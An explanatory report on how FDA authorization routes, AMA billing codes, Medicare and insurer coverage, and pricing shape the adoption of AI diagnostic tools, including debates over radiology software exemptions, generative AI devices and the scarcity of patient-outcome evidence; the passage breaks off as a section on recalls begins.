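# How Regulatory Approval and Billing Codes Shape the Adoption of AI Diagnostic Tools in Medicine

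## What has to happen before a clinic uses an AI diagnostic tool?

AI diagnostic tools are computer programs that analyse patient data, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing, and return a finding, measurement or risk score for use in diagnosis. Some are built into scanners, and others are separate programs that a hospital adds to its existing equipment. A recent example is DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which marks suspected abnormalities on chest radiographs. DeepHealth received permission to market it in the United States in September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

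That permission came from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates drugs and medical devices. Other bodies decide whether a clinic can bill for using such a tool, whether insurers will pay the bill, and how much they will pay. A hospital or clinic then has to buy the tool, and its staff have to use it. The usual path looks like this:

| Step | Who decides | The question |
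|---|---|---|
| Working algorithm | The developer | Does the software give correct answers on new patients' data? |
| FDA authorization | The FDA | Is the device safe and effective for its intended use? |
| Billing code | A panel of the American Medical Association | Is this a distinct service that needs its own name on a claim? |
| Coverage | Medicare, Medicaid and commercial insurers | Should we pay for this service for these patients? |
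| Price | The same insurers | How much should we pay, and does another payment already include it? |
| Purchase | The hospital or clinic | Is the tool worth its cost to us? |
| Routine use | Doctors and other staff | Does the result help with this patient? |

### Permission to sell

The FDA has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of health software from that definition, including administrative programs, wellness apps and electronic patient records. It also excluded some programs that give doctors recommendations, if the doctor can independently check the basis for the advice. Software that reads medical images still counts as a medical device.

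The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI tools so far have been in the middle class and have reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Two less common routes serve new types of device and the highest-risk ones. The term "FDA authorization" covers all three routes.

FDA's part in payment ends once it has evaluated a device. Its *Medical Device Coverage Initiatives* describes the agency's principal role as evaluating safety and effectiveness, after which insurers and other organizations make their own decisions.

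### Who pays

The National Institutes of Health's *Reimbursement Knowledge Guide for Medical Devices* (2024) divides American health insurers into three large groups. Medicare is the federal insurance for people 65 and older and for some disabled people. Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund jointly, insures people on low incomes. Commercial insurers sell plans to employers and individuals. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare and sets national rules for Medicaid, but it leaves most Medicaid coverage decisions to the states, so coverage of a new device can differ from state to state.

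Much of this money is paid through fee-for-service, which means that the insurer pays for each service a clinic delivers, with separate payments for taking an X-ray and for a radiologist's reading of it. Under this arrangement, an AI tool brings a clinic extra income if the insurer pays separately for its use or if it lets staff complete more of the services they already bill. A tool that does neither adds to the clinic's expenses without adding income, even if its results are good.

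Traditional Medicare pays a fee for each service. Many people on Medicare instead choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides their Medicare benefits under contract. According to *Coverage of New Medical Technologies in Medicare*, a policy statement from AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, these plans must cover everything that the hospital and medical parts of traditional Medicare cover, and may cover more.

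Commercial insurers have more freedom to write their own coverage rules and negotiate their own prices, and they can leave patients with very different shares of the bill. But NIH advises companies that commercial insurers often follow Medicare's lead because of CMS's central position in the public programs. Medicare Advantage probably adds to the effect, since an insurer that sells both kinds of plan has to apply Medicare's decisions to some of its customers and justify any different decision for the rest. Medicare is therefore the first insurer for the maker of an AI tool to persuade, even when most of the patients who would benefit are too young for it.

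### Code, coverage and price

A clinic bills an insurer by sending a claim that lists each service by code. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the main set, the CPT codes, each of which identifies one medical service. CMS maintains a second set, mostly for drugs, supplies and equipment. The AMA's CPT Editorial Panel decides whether a new service gets a CPT code. It grants permanent (Category I) codes to established services and temporary (Category III) codes to emerging ones. The AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice* presents the temporary codes as a way to collect data on how often clinicians use a service and with what results, before the evidence is strong enough for a permanent code.

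Some tools need no new billing code. CMS expects many new technologies to fit under existing codes, coverage rules and prices, according to *Getting Started*, its guide for companies that want Medicare to pay for their products. A clinic using such a tool can bill as before, but its payment also stays the same.

Coverage is an insurer's decision to pay for a service for certain patients. CMS's *Medicare Coverage of Items and Services* lists three conditions for Medicare coverage. The service must fall within a benefit category established by law, the law must not exclude it, and it must be "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating illness or injury. Diagnostic X-rays are an established category, so the main question for a chest X-ray tool is whether it meets the third condition. An accurate tool may still not meet it. NIH warns that Medicare does not usually cover imaging devices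 whose results neither diagnose a condition nor inform a treatment decision.

Medicare coverage is harder still to get for screening people who have no symptoms. If the law does not already name a preventive service, Medicare can add it only if the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of experts, recommends it with a grade of A or B. An AI tool can therefore meet Medicare's conditions when it reads an image for a patient with a cough, but not when it reads the same kind of image for a healthy person at a check-up.

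CMS can issue a national coverage determination, but it seldom does. Most coverage decisions are made by the private contractors that process Medicare claims, each for its own region. A contractor may publish a local policy, but where neither a national nor a local policy exists, it reviews claims one at a time, so a clinic may not know whether it will get paid until after it has used the tool.

In most accounts, setting the price is the last step. An insurer bases it on the time of doctors and staff, and on the equipment, supplies and overhead needed to deliver the service. Medicare has several price lists, including the Physician Fee Schedule for services that doctors and other clinicians bill, and the outpatient payment system for hospital outpatient care. In its hospital payment systems, CMS often includes the cost of a device in the payment for the visit or stay. This is called packaging,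 and it means the hospital receives the same amount whether or not it used the device.

### Four decisions in no fixed order

Authorization, billing codes, coverage and price are separate decisions because they follow different rules and require different evidence. The FDA evaluates the device and its intended use. The AMA's panel evaluates the service the clinician performs. Insurers evaluate what the service does for their own members, and the cost of delivering it is considered only after that.

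Completing one step therefore does little to secure the next. According to CMS, a clinic can put a new technology's CMS-issued code on a Medicare claim, but having the code does not guarantee coverage or an established payment rate. Likewise, a national CMS decision to cover a service does not assign it a code or set a payment amount. A tool can be authorized but have no code, have a code but no coverage, or be covered at a rate below the clinic's costs.

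The decisions also do not have to follow the order of the table. CMS treats them as separate procedures that can run one after another or at the same time, and it asks companies to contact it around the time they apply to the FDA. NIH's *Reimbursement Knowledge Guide for Diagnostics* (2024) recommends starting well before that. The advice makes sense because a company that designs its study only to satisfy the FDA may later find that insurers want different evidence, and have to run a second study while its product is already on sale. Medicare can even pay for certain investigational devices while the FDA is still reviewing them.

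An imaginary program that marks signs of a collapsed lung on chest X-rays illustrates the process. Its maker tests it on thousands of old X-rays and shows the FDA that it performs about as well as a similar program already on the market, and the FDA clears it. The AMA's panel grants it a temporary billing code. Medicare has no national policy on such software, so the regional contractors decide whether to cover it. One pays doctors' offices for it, and another rejects the claims because it sees no evidence that the result changes treatment. For hospital outpatients, CMS treats the software as part of the X-ray and does not pay for it separately. One hospital buys the program anyway because its emergency doctors wait hours for a radiologist at night, while a second hospital nearby decides it cannot justify the licence fee. At the first hospital, the night staff come to rely on the program,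 but the daytime radiologists get tired of its false alarms and stop looking at the marks.

### Purchase and use

The last two steps have no public procedure, and outsiders see less of them. In *Medical Device Reimbursement*, a guide for device makers, Chen (2026) argues that hospitals cannot afford a device that has no route to payment, and that doctors have no financial reason to use it. This is too strong as a general rule. Hospitals buy many things that no insurer pays for separately, such as record systems and scheduling software, when they expect to save time or avoid mistakes. The claim is more plausible for a small clinic, which spreads a licence fee over fewer patients.

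A buyer also has to judge the tool's medical value, which the FDA's decision only partly establishes. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, distinguishes authorization from clinical validation. A hospital may have to find out for itself whether a tool will help its own patients, on its own scanners and with its own staff. It also has to connect the software to the image archive, train people and decide what happens when the program and the radiologist disagree.

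### Many authorized tools, few codes

The FDA's public list of authorized AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Radiology accounted for 1,230 of them, or 76%, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154 and neurology with 76. The FDA authorized 18 such devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

Most of the companies behind these devices are new to the process. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* summarizes a study by the radiologist Pouyan Golshani and colleagues of the 1,430 devices on the list with decisions up to the end of 2025. The study found that 502 of 740 companies had a single authorized device, which leaves each of them one product from which to recover the expense of seeking a code, coverage and a price. Large areas of medicine were almost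 absent from the list, which had nine devices in pathology and none in psychiatry.

Billing codes are far scarcer. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the panel has accepted 43 codes it classifies as AI services for code years 2021 to 2028, up from one in 2021.

Comparing 1,614 with 43 gives a fair first impression of the gap, but the numbers count different things. A CPT code identifies a service, so competing products can share one, and some tools are billed under older codes unrelated to AI. The 43 codes include some for uses outside diagnosis, such as insulin dosing, and some that clinics cannot use until 2027 or 2028.

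The FDA's total is also imprecise. The agency's web page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* states that its list is not comprehensive. Staff identify devices mainly by searching for AI-related terms in the public summaries of authorization decisions and in device classifications, so they can miss a device whose summary never uses such a term. They add some devices late because the summary was not yet public. The list also includes devices that don't diagnose anything, such as software for planning procedures.

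This doesn't give an exact ratio, but an older count of payments suggests the same thing. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, cites trade reporting from mid-2024 that CMS had assigned payment for only about 10 of the devices on the FDA's list. The list had 882 entries that May and 950 by August.

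## How does an AI diagnostic tool get FDA authorization?

A company that wants to sell an AI diagnostic tool in the United States takes one of three FDA routes. The tool's risk class and whether a similar device is already on the market largely determine the route, the evidence the company has to collect and the cost of the application.

### Three classes and three routes

The classes reflect how much control a type of device needs, according to FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025). Class I devices need only general controls, which apply to every device and include registering with the FDA and labelling the product honestly. Class II devices also need special controls, which are rules specific to one type of device, such as performance standards or monitoring after sale. A device is class III if even special controls would not give reasonable assurance of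 its safety and effectiveness, and it supports life, is very important for preventing harm, or carries an unreasonable risk of injury.

Most AI diagnostic tools are in class II and need 510(k) clearance, which goes roughly like this:

1. The maker chooses a predicate, which must be a device legally on the market that did not itself require premarket approval.
2. It shows that its own device has the same intended use as the predicate. If the intended use is different, the comparison fails.
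3. It compares the technology. The new algorithm can work differently, but the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.
4. For an AI tool, those data usually come from running the software on scans or tracings that played no part in its training. The maker compares the results with a reference standard, such as the verdict of an expert panel or a biopsy.
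5. FDA reviewers check the submission, often put it on hold while the company answers questions, and then clear or refuse the device.

A maker that can't find a suitable predicate can request De Novo classification. It has to describe the device's risks, propose controls for them, and show that with those controls the likely benefits outweigh the risks. This often takes a clinical study as well as tests on stored images. If the FDA agrees, it puts the device in class I or II and writes a regulation that defines the new device type and any special controls.

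Class III devices need premarket approval. The maker must prove that its own device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, instead of relying on a comparison with an existing device. Few AI tools still need this approval, partly because the FDA has moved some types down a class. Carey, in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, notes that the agency moved medical image analyzers from class III to class II, including software that marks possible breast cancers on mammograms and possible nodules on chest X-rays.

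The fees in the table below come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply to fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The time goals come from Biocom California's *User Fee Agreement MDUFA V* (2023), a trade group's summary of the FDA's agreement with industry, which runs to 2027. The number of AI devices comes from *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025), which counted 1,247 entries on the FDA's list in July 2025.

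| Route | Who uses it | FDA's time goal | Standard fee | Small-business fee | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Makers of devices with a predicate | 90 FDA days | $28,653 | $7,163 | 1,195 (96%) |
| De Novo classification | Makers of new types of low or moderate risk | 150 FDA days, for 70% of requests | $191,020 | $47,755 | 36 (3%) |
| Premarket approval | Makers of class III devices | 180 FDA days, for 90% of submissions | $636,732 | $159,183 | 16 (1%) |

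Later counts are similar. The study summarized by AuntMinnie found that 1,376 of 1,430 AI devices authorized through the end of 2025 had come through 510(k). *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a tally by the consultancy Innolitics, counts 84 of 86 for that quarter. 510(k) submissions also far outnumber De Novo requests for devices of all kinds. In fiscal 2025 the FDA received 4,151 510(k) submissions and 69 De Novo requests, according to its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

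Waiting times are harder to predict than fees. The FDA counts only the days it spends working on a submission, called "FDA days", and stops the clock when it sends the company questions. A 510(k) that meets the 90-day goal can therefore take much longer by the calendar. The FDA also negotiates goals for total time. In a draft agreement for 2028 to 2032, the goal for 510(k) decisions falls from 128 calendar days to 112 over the five years, while the goal for premarket approval stays at 285, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site. These figures could still change because the agreement, announced in July 2026, is a draft (Brossi, Werner and Klock, 2026, *FDA Releases Draft Commitments Letter for Medical Devices Review, Public Meeting Scheduled*).

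### How one De Novo opens the way for others

A De Novo is slower and costs almost seven times as much in fees as a 510(k), but the FDA only has to grant it once for each type of device. Competitors can then use the first product as the predicate for their own 510(k)s.

In 2018, Viz.ai's stroke software received the first De Novo authorization for AI triage software, according to AI Health Global's *FDA Cleared AI Health Tools*. The program looked for signs of a blocked large artery in the brain and alerted a specialist so that the scan would be reviewed sooner. With that decision, the FDA created a device type called radiological computer-aided triage and notification software. Its special controls require, among other things, test results showing that the software triages effectively, for instance by shortening the time before a doctor reviews an urgent scan.

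The definition covers software that helps prioritize medical images, and is not limited to strokes or the brain. Viz.ai has since received more than 50 clearances through 510(k), including ones for bleeding in the brain, aneurysms and blood clots in the lungs. Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology software company, also used a 510(k) for a program that looks for damaged brain tissue on CT scans taken without contrast dye. AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai wins U.S. FDA clearance for acute infarct triage* reports that the program's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, is 89.2% on thin image slices and 85.7% on thick ones. *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA cleared triage software from a2z Radiology AI that flags ten abdominal and pelvic findings, including appendicitis and ureteral stones.

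Dentistry followed a similar course. 3Shape obtained a 510(k) for software that checks 3D scans of the mouth for tooth decay, wear, plaque and receding gums. Its predicate was an earlier De Novo granted to Dental Monitoring. According to Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026), the FDA gave 3Shape's product its own three-letter product code because the existing dental codes were for X-ray images. A new product code therefore does not mean a device took the De Novo route.

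### Why intended use matters

A device's intended use is the maker's statement of what the device does, which patients it is for and who will use it. Two companies can train similar algorithms on similar scans and still need different evidence because one claims more for its product.

Makers claim the least for triage tools, which move suspicious scans up the queue. A radiologist still reads every scan, so any the software misses are read in their normal order. The maker mainly has to show how often the software flags the right scans and how quickly it sends the alert.

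Detection software marks suspected lesions on an image. Diagnostic software scores how suspicious a finding is, sometimes one the doctor has already picked out. Because both can change what the doctor concludes, the FDA often wants a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same cases with and without the software. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes a letter in which the FDA argued that testing whether software finds lesions takes different methods from testing whether it scores a known lesion correctly.

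The most demanding case is a tool like IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without human oversight (Zhou and Gattinger, 2024, *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech*). A reader study would make little sense for such a device, because no doctor reads the images. IDx-DR's maker had to show that the software was accurate on its own, on patients in the kind of clinic that would use it.

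A claim can also be narrower than a buyer might expect. Clairity's Allix5, which received De Novo authorization in May 2025, uses machine learning to estimate a woman's future risk of breast cancer from images. Carey reports that its intended use excludes detecting or diagnosing cancer, informing treatment, and guiding how a doctor reads the exam.

The American College of Radiology (2026), the main professional body for US radiologists, told the FDA that some of these statements don't make clear which user is supposed to interpret the result. If a hospital installs a tool with an unclear statement across many departments, staff who could not read the scan themselves may rely on it, and the accuracy figures in the maker's submission may not hold when they use it.

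### Software the FDA does not review

A program that gives doctors recommendations can skip all three routes under the 21st Century Cures Act, but only if it meets four criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
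- It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The first criterion keeps radiology and heart-tracing software under FDA review, even if its output is clearly explained. Under the third, software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exemption. Programs that analyze the text and numbers in a patient's record are harder to classify, particularly when the doctor can't see how the program reached its answer.

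On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on how it applies the criteria. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options failed the third criterion. Under the 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software is still legally a device, so the FDA could start requiring a submission for it without a new law.

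In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, describes two radiology uses as reversals of the FDA's 2022 position. Language models seem to have an opening because a model that reads a scan fails the first criterion, but one that works from a radiologist's written findings may not.

Several companies already build products with these limits in mind. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market stay around the edges of what the FDA regulates, for example by handling administrative work.

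### Updating a model after authorization

An ordinary 510(k) covers the device as the FDA reviewed it. If the maker later changes the device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, it has to submit a new 510(k). This works for a product that changes every few years but is awkward for an AI model, which its maker could improve by retraining on new data, and which may lose accuracy when hospitals buy different scanners or treat different patients. If each improvement requires a new submission, the maker has a reason to leave the old model in place.

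The maker of an AI tool can update it without a new FDA submission if the FDA authorized a predetermined change control plan covering those updates along with the device. The plan is part of the original submission and describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. For example, the maker of a chest X-ray tool might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner and commit to releasing the new version only if its sensitivity on a fixed set of test images does not fall. The changes have to stay within the device's intended use, so a plan for a triage tool can't turn it into a diagnostic one.

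The FDA accepted predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency issued guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. Uptake has been modest. IntuitionLabs cites a rate of 10.2% of new AI clearances by 2025, and Innolitics counted 12 authorizations out of 86 that mentioned a plan in the second quarter of 2026.

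Some makers instead use a Special 510(k), a shorter submission for changes to a company's own cleared device. Innolitics counted 12 in the same quarter, which makers used to change outputs, patient populations and the way the software fits into clinical work. The FDA still reviews each change, but the maker doesn't have to foresee it years ahead.

### The proposal to exempt radiology software

In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let experienced makers skip the 510(k) for certain new radiology software used in triage, detection and diagnosis. The company said in *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* that the affected product codes account for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list.

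To qualify for the exemption, a company would have needed an earlier 510(k) clearance, which for triage software had to be a triage clearance. It would also have had to monitor its products after release, publish certain information and train users. The existing special controls would have stayed in force. If the FDA had not responded to the petition within 180 days, the law would have treated it as granted.

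Harrison.ai sells software abroad that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once, which is closer to how a radiologist works, but its nine US clearances cover only 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CTs. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company blames US evidence rules, particularly reader studies, which are slow and expensive to run. It also points to a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033. Delaying a tool can also harm patients if they are waiting for someone to read their X-rays.

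Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition, Carey reports. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products, including those with new kinds of architecture, as well as small changes to old ones. The American College of Radiology worried that the work of checking devices would move from the FDA to hospitals and practices, which are not paid for it. It also warned that exempt devices would no longer have the FDA's public 510(k) summaries, which buyers use to compare products. A permanent CPT billing code requires FDA clearance or approval where the law demands it, and the college thought an optional exemption could make it harder for a service to get a code.

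The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. According to Carey, its main argument was that clearance for one device doesn't show that the company will choose the right data, reference standard and test methods for a different disease. The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would easily notice errors. When software marks a spot on a screening mammogram, the doctor often can't tell whether the mark is right without a biopsy. The petition would also have let companies judge for themselves whether their monitoring plans matched the risk.

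In its letter, the FDA reported that over several years it had put every 510(k) submission under one of the affected product codes on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Many of the applicants already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA took this as evidence that experience does not guarantee good testing, while Harrison.ai took it as a sign that the requirements are wrong, since even experienced companies can't meet them at the first attempt.

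The hold rate alone can't settle this because it doesn't show whether the companies then fixed real weaknesses in their products or only produced more paperwork about products that were already good. Even so, the FDA has the better argument against this particular exemption, because the petition offered no other way to catch a badly tested device before doctors used it. Harrison.ai's separate complaint about reader studies has some support among radiologists. The American College of Radiology suggested that if exempt devices went only to doctors qualified to read images independently, the FDA could consider judging the devices on the software's own accuracy instead of through reader studies.

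In January 2021, the first Trump administration had gone further, proposing to lift 510(k) review from broad classes of AI software. Radiology groups objected, and the Biden administration shelved the plan, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*. For now, the FDA suggests that companies in Harrison.ai's position use change control plans. Harrison.ai replies that these plans help with updates but don't make it easier to bring a tool with many findings to market initially.

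### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains on broad data and then adapts to particular tasks. Because one such model could cover many findings without a separate algorithm for each, the dispute over evidence matters more than it did a few years ago.

The FDA has no separate route for AI tools built on foundation models and has started to clear them through 510(k). Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reports that DeepHealth's Chest XRay is among the first cleared chest X-ray products derived from a foundation model. Earlier in 2026, Aidoc, a large radiology AI company, received clearance for triage software built on a foundation model. Both products give the doctor a familiar kind of result, a mark on an image or an alert, which the FDA can compare with a reference standard as it would for any older tool.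 The agency evaluates the finished device and its intended use, regardless of the underlying model.

### Generative AI

Generative AI is harder to test because it produces new text or images, and there are too many possible outputs to check one by one. A program that drafts radiology reports can word the same finding in many ways, leave out a finding it detected, or describe one that isn't there.

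Whether the FDA has authorized a generative AI device depends on the definition. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not authorized any. Yet in June the company UpDoc announced a clearance for what it calls the first medical software with a patient-facing large language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device* points out that the FDA's summary of that decision describes something narrower. The software talks with patients and records their blood sugar, meals and symptoms, but it follows insulin-dosing instructions set by a physician. In 2024 the FDA defined a generative AI device as one in which generative methods are integral. The agency may not count UpDoc's software because the language model collects information and does not decide the dose. The software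 does not diagnose anything, and no cleared tool writes diagnostic reports yet.

Several AI diagnostic tools in development have the FDA's Breakthrough Devices designation. A maker can request it for a device that may diagnose or treat a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively. The designation gives the maker more contact with FDA staff and priority in review, but not permission to sell. Many designated devices take years to get that permission or never get it. Biocom California's summary lists 752 designations and 56 marketing authorizations by early 2023.

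Cognita, a unit of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, received the FDA's breakthrough device designation in March 2026 for a model that assesses chest X-rays and drafts a report. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) cites preliminary data in which the model made reading 18% more efficient. Aidoc received the designation in June for a similar tool, according to *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). Harrison.ai announced its own designation in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

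Doctors may accept a well-written draft without looking closely enough at the image. One specialist in a news story reposted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) thinks drafted reports are inevitable, but asks whether radiologists would dilute their expertise by accepting mediocre ones.

The FDA set out its thinking in a discussion paper on August 18, 2026. The agency stresses in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that risk would depend on how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting on its own, and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

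Before release, the maker would test the device somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors, starting with standard sets of questions and cases. It would then confirm the results in something closer to practice, for example by running the software alongside normal care without letting its answers affect patients. After release, the maker might repeat the tests at intervals and have clinicians review samples of the output. The FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has endorsed this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

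Another proposal would let developers that sell models to device makers file confidential information with the FDA. Device makers could refer to that file in their own applications with the developer's permission, but they would still have to evaluate the finished product.

Covington's lawyers criticize the paper for not explaining which generative functions count as devices, how the proposed risk levels match the three existing classes, or how much evidence each level would need. They also note that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but its main guidance only years later, and set policy through individual decisions in the meantime. If generative AI follows the same course, the first companies to apply will have to learn the rules as they go, and Levy Friedman said nobody wants to be the test case.

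The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part view of risk but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make developers responsible for how the devices perform, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Who is responsible matters more if the FDA lets devices onto the market with less evidence, because someone then has to monitor them and pay for the monitoring.

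## What does FDA authorization show about benefit to patients?

For most AI diagnostic tools, FDA authorization shows that the software gave accurate enough results on a set of test cases. It rarely shows that patients live longer, recover better or avoid unnecessary treatment when their doctors use the tool. Insurers want evidence of these benefits, and a company may have little of it even after the FDA authorizes its tool.

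### Accuracy, decisions and health

| Kind of evidence | What researchers measure | Typical study |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stored cases | How often the result matches a reference standard | Running the software on old scans |
| Effect on clinicians' decisions | Whether doctors diagnose or treat differently with the tool | A reader study, or a comparison of care with and without the tool |
| Effect on patients' health | Deaths, complications, disability, quality of life | A randomized trial that follows patients |

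An accurate AI tool may not change doctors' decisions or improve patients' health. For example, a program that finds very small blood clots in the lungs changes little if radiologists already see nearly all of them. If it finds clots they would have missed, doctors may prescribe more blood thinners. These drugs can cause bleeding, and some of the clots would have dissolved without treatment, so patients could end up worse off.

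Accuracy figures can also mislead because test sets often contain far more disease than a clinic sees. Suppose a program catches 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. On a test set of 500 sick and 500 healthy people, it raises 450 correct alerts and 50 false ones. In a clinic where only 10 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the same program raises 9 correct alerts and 99 false ones.

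For a 510(k), the FDA usually asks for accuracy on stored cases, sometimes with a reader study. Makers of new or high-risk devices more often have to study patients, but even these studies may measure only accuracy. The clinic study of IDx-DR, for example, could not show whether fewer patients went blind.

### Medicare's "reasonable and necessary" test

Medicare's most important coverage condition for AI diagnostic tools is that a service be "reasonable and necessary". In its proposed rule *Medicare Coverage of Innovative Technology (MCIT) and Definition of "Reasonable and Necessary"* (2020), CMS acknowledged that no regulation set out the factors behind this test. Its policy had long been to ask whether a service was safe and effective, not experimental, and appropriate. CMS put a definition into a final rule in January 2021 but repealed the rule that November, before it took effect (CMS,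 2021). Medicare's regional contractors apply the same test when they write local policies.

The FDA and Medicare both use the words "safe and effective" in their standards, but for different decisions. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a device, as Bloomberg Law explains, while Medicare decides separately whether to pay for its use. Courts have repeatedly accepted this difference, according to *Authority of Medicare to Limit Coverage of FDA-Approved Products*, a legal review. Medicare can refuse to cover an authorized product, or cover it only for some uses.

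In August 2026, CMS gave a clearer idea of the evidence it wants when it proposed a faster coverage route for some new devices. Under the *Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device Coverage Pathway* (2026), known as RAPID, a company would have to show that its device improves health outcomes for people on Medicare. In *RAPID Device Coverage*, Newberger and Lenz (2026) explain that such outcomes concern how a patient feels, functions or survives.

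Few diagnostic tests have evidence that strong, yet Medicare covers many that lack it. NIH advises that an imaging result should diagnose a condition or inform a treatment decision, which suggests a lower bar for ordinary coverage. The maker of an AI tool may therefore persuade a Medicare contractor to cover it by showing that its results change how doctors treat patients. Persuading a contractor is harder for a company that can show only that its tool is accurate on old scans.

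### How many tools have evidence on patients' health?

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, tried to count the authorized AI devices that had been tested on patient outcomes. They combined the FDA's list with a catalogue from the American College of Radiology, which gave them 1,357 devices authorized up to December 5, 2025. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each device together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's public 510(k) summaries, looked up those trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, and searched PubMed for papers on them.

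Thirty-four devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered trial. Twelve had results on the registry, and 12 had a paper in a peer-reviewed journal. Only three (0.2%) had a trial whose main endpoint was a patient-centred outcome, such as death, serious illness, quality of life or the ability to function. The main endpoint was accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 of the 34 trials, and a process measure, such as workflow, in the other three.

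Radiology, the largest field, had registered trials for only three of its 1,059 devices, compared with 12 of 126 in cardiovascular medicine. Anesthesiology had none for its 22 devices. Of the 34 trials, 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer, and companies sponsored 32. Only nine trials reported results for any subgroup of patients, usually by sex or age.

The count of three is a minimum because the researchers' search could miss trials. They found trials mainly through links in FDA summaries, and a summary written at clearance can't link to a trial that begins later. They could not read every summary, did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and had no access to companies' unpublished ones. They also recorded no trial conducted entirely in one country outside the United States. They appear to have missed the Swedish MASAI trial, discussed below, which is in the same registry and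 tested software that the FDA has authorized.

The true number is probably higher, but even if the researchers missed nine in ten such trials, only about 2% of devices would have one. A bigger problem is that they did not examine devices without AI, so their count can't show whether AI tools have worse evidence than other scanners, monitors and software that came through the same FDA route.

### Recalls and missing validation data

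Missing evidence would be more worrying if the tools that lack it also failed more often. Two research groups have looked at whether these tools are recalled more often, meaning that the maker corrects them or takes them off the market.

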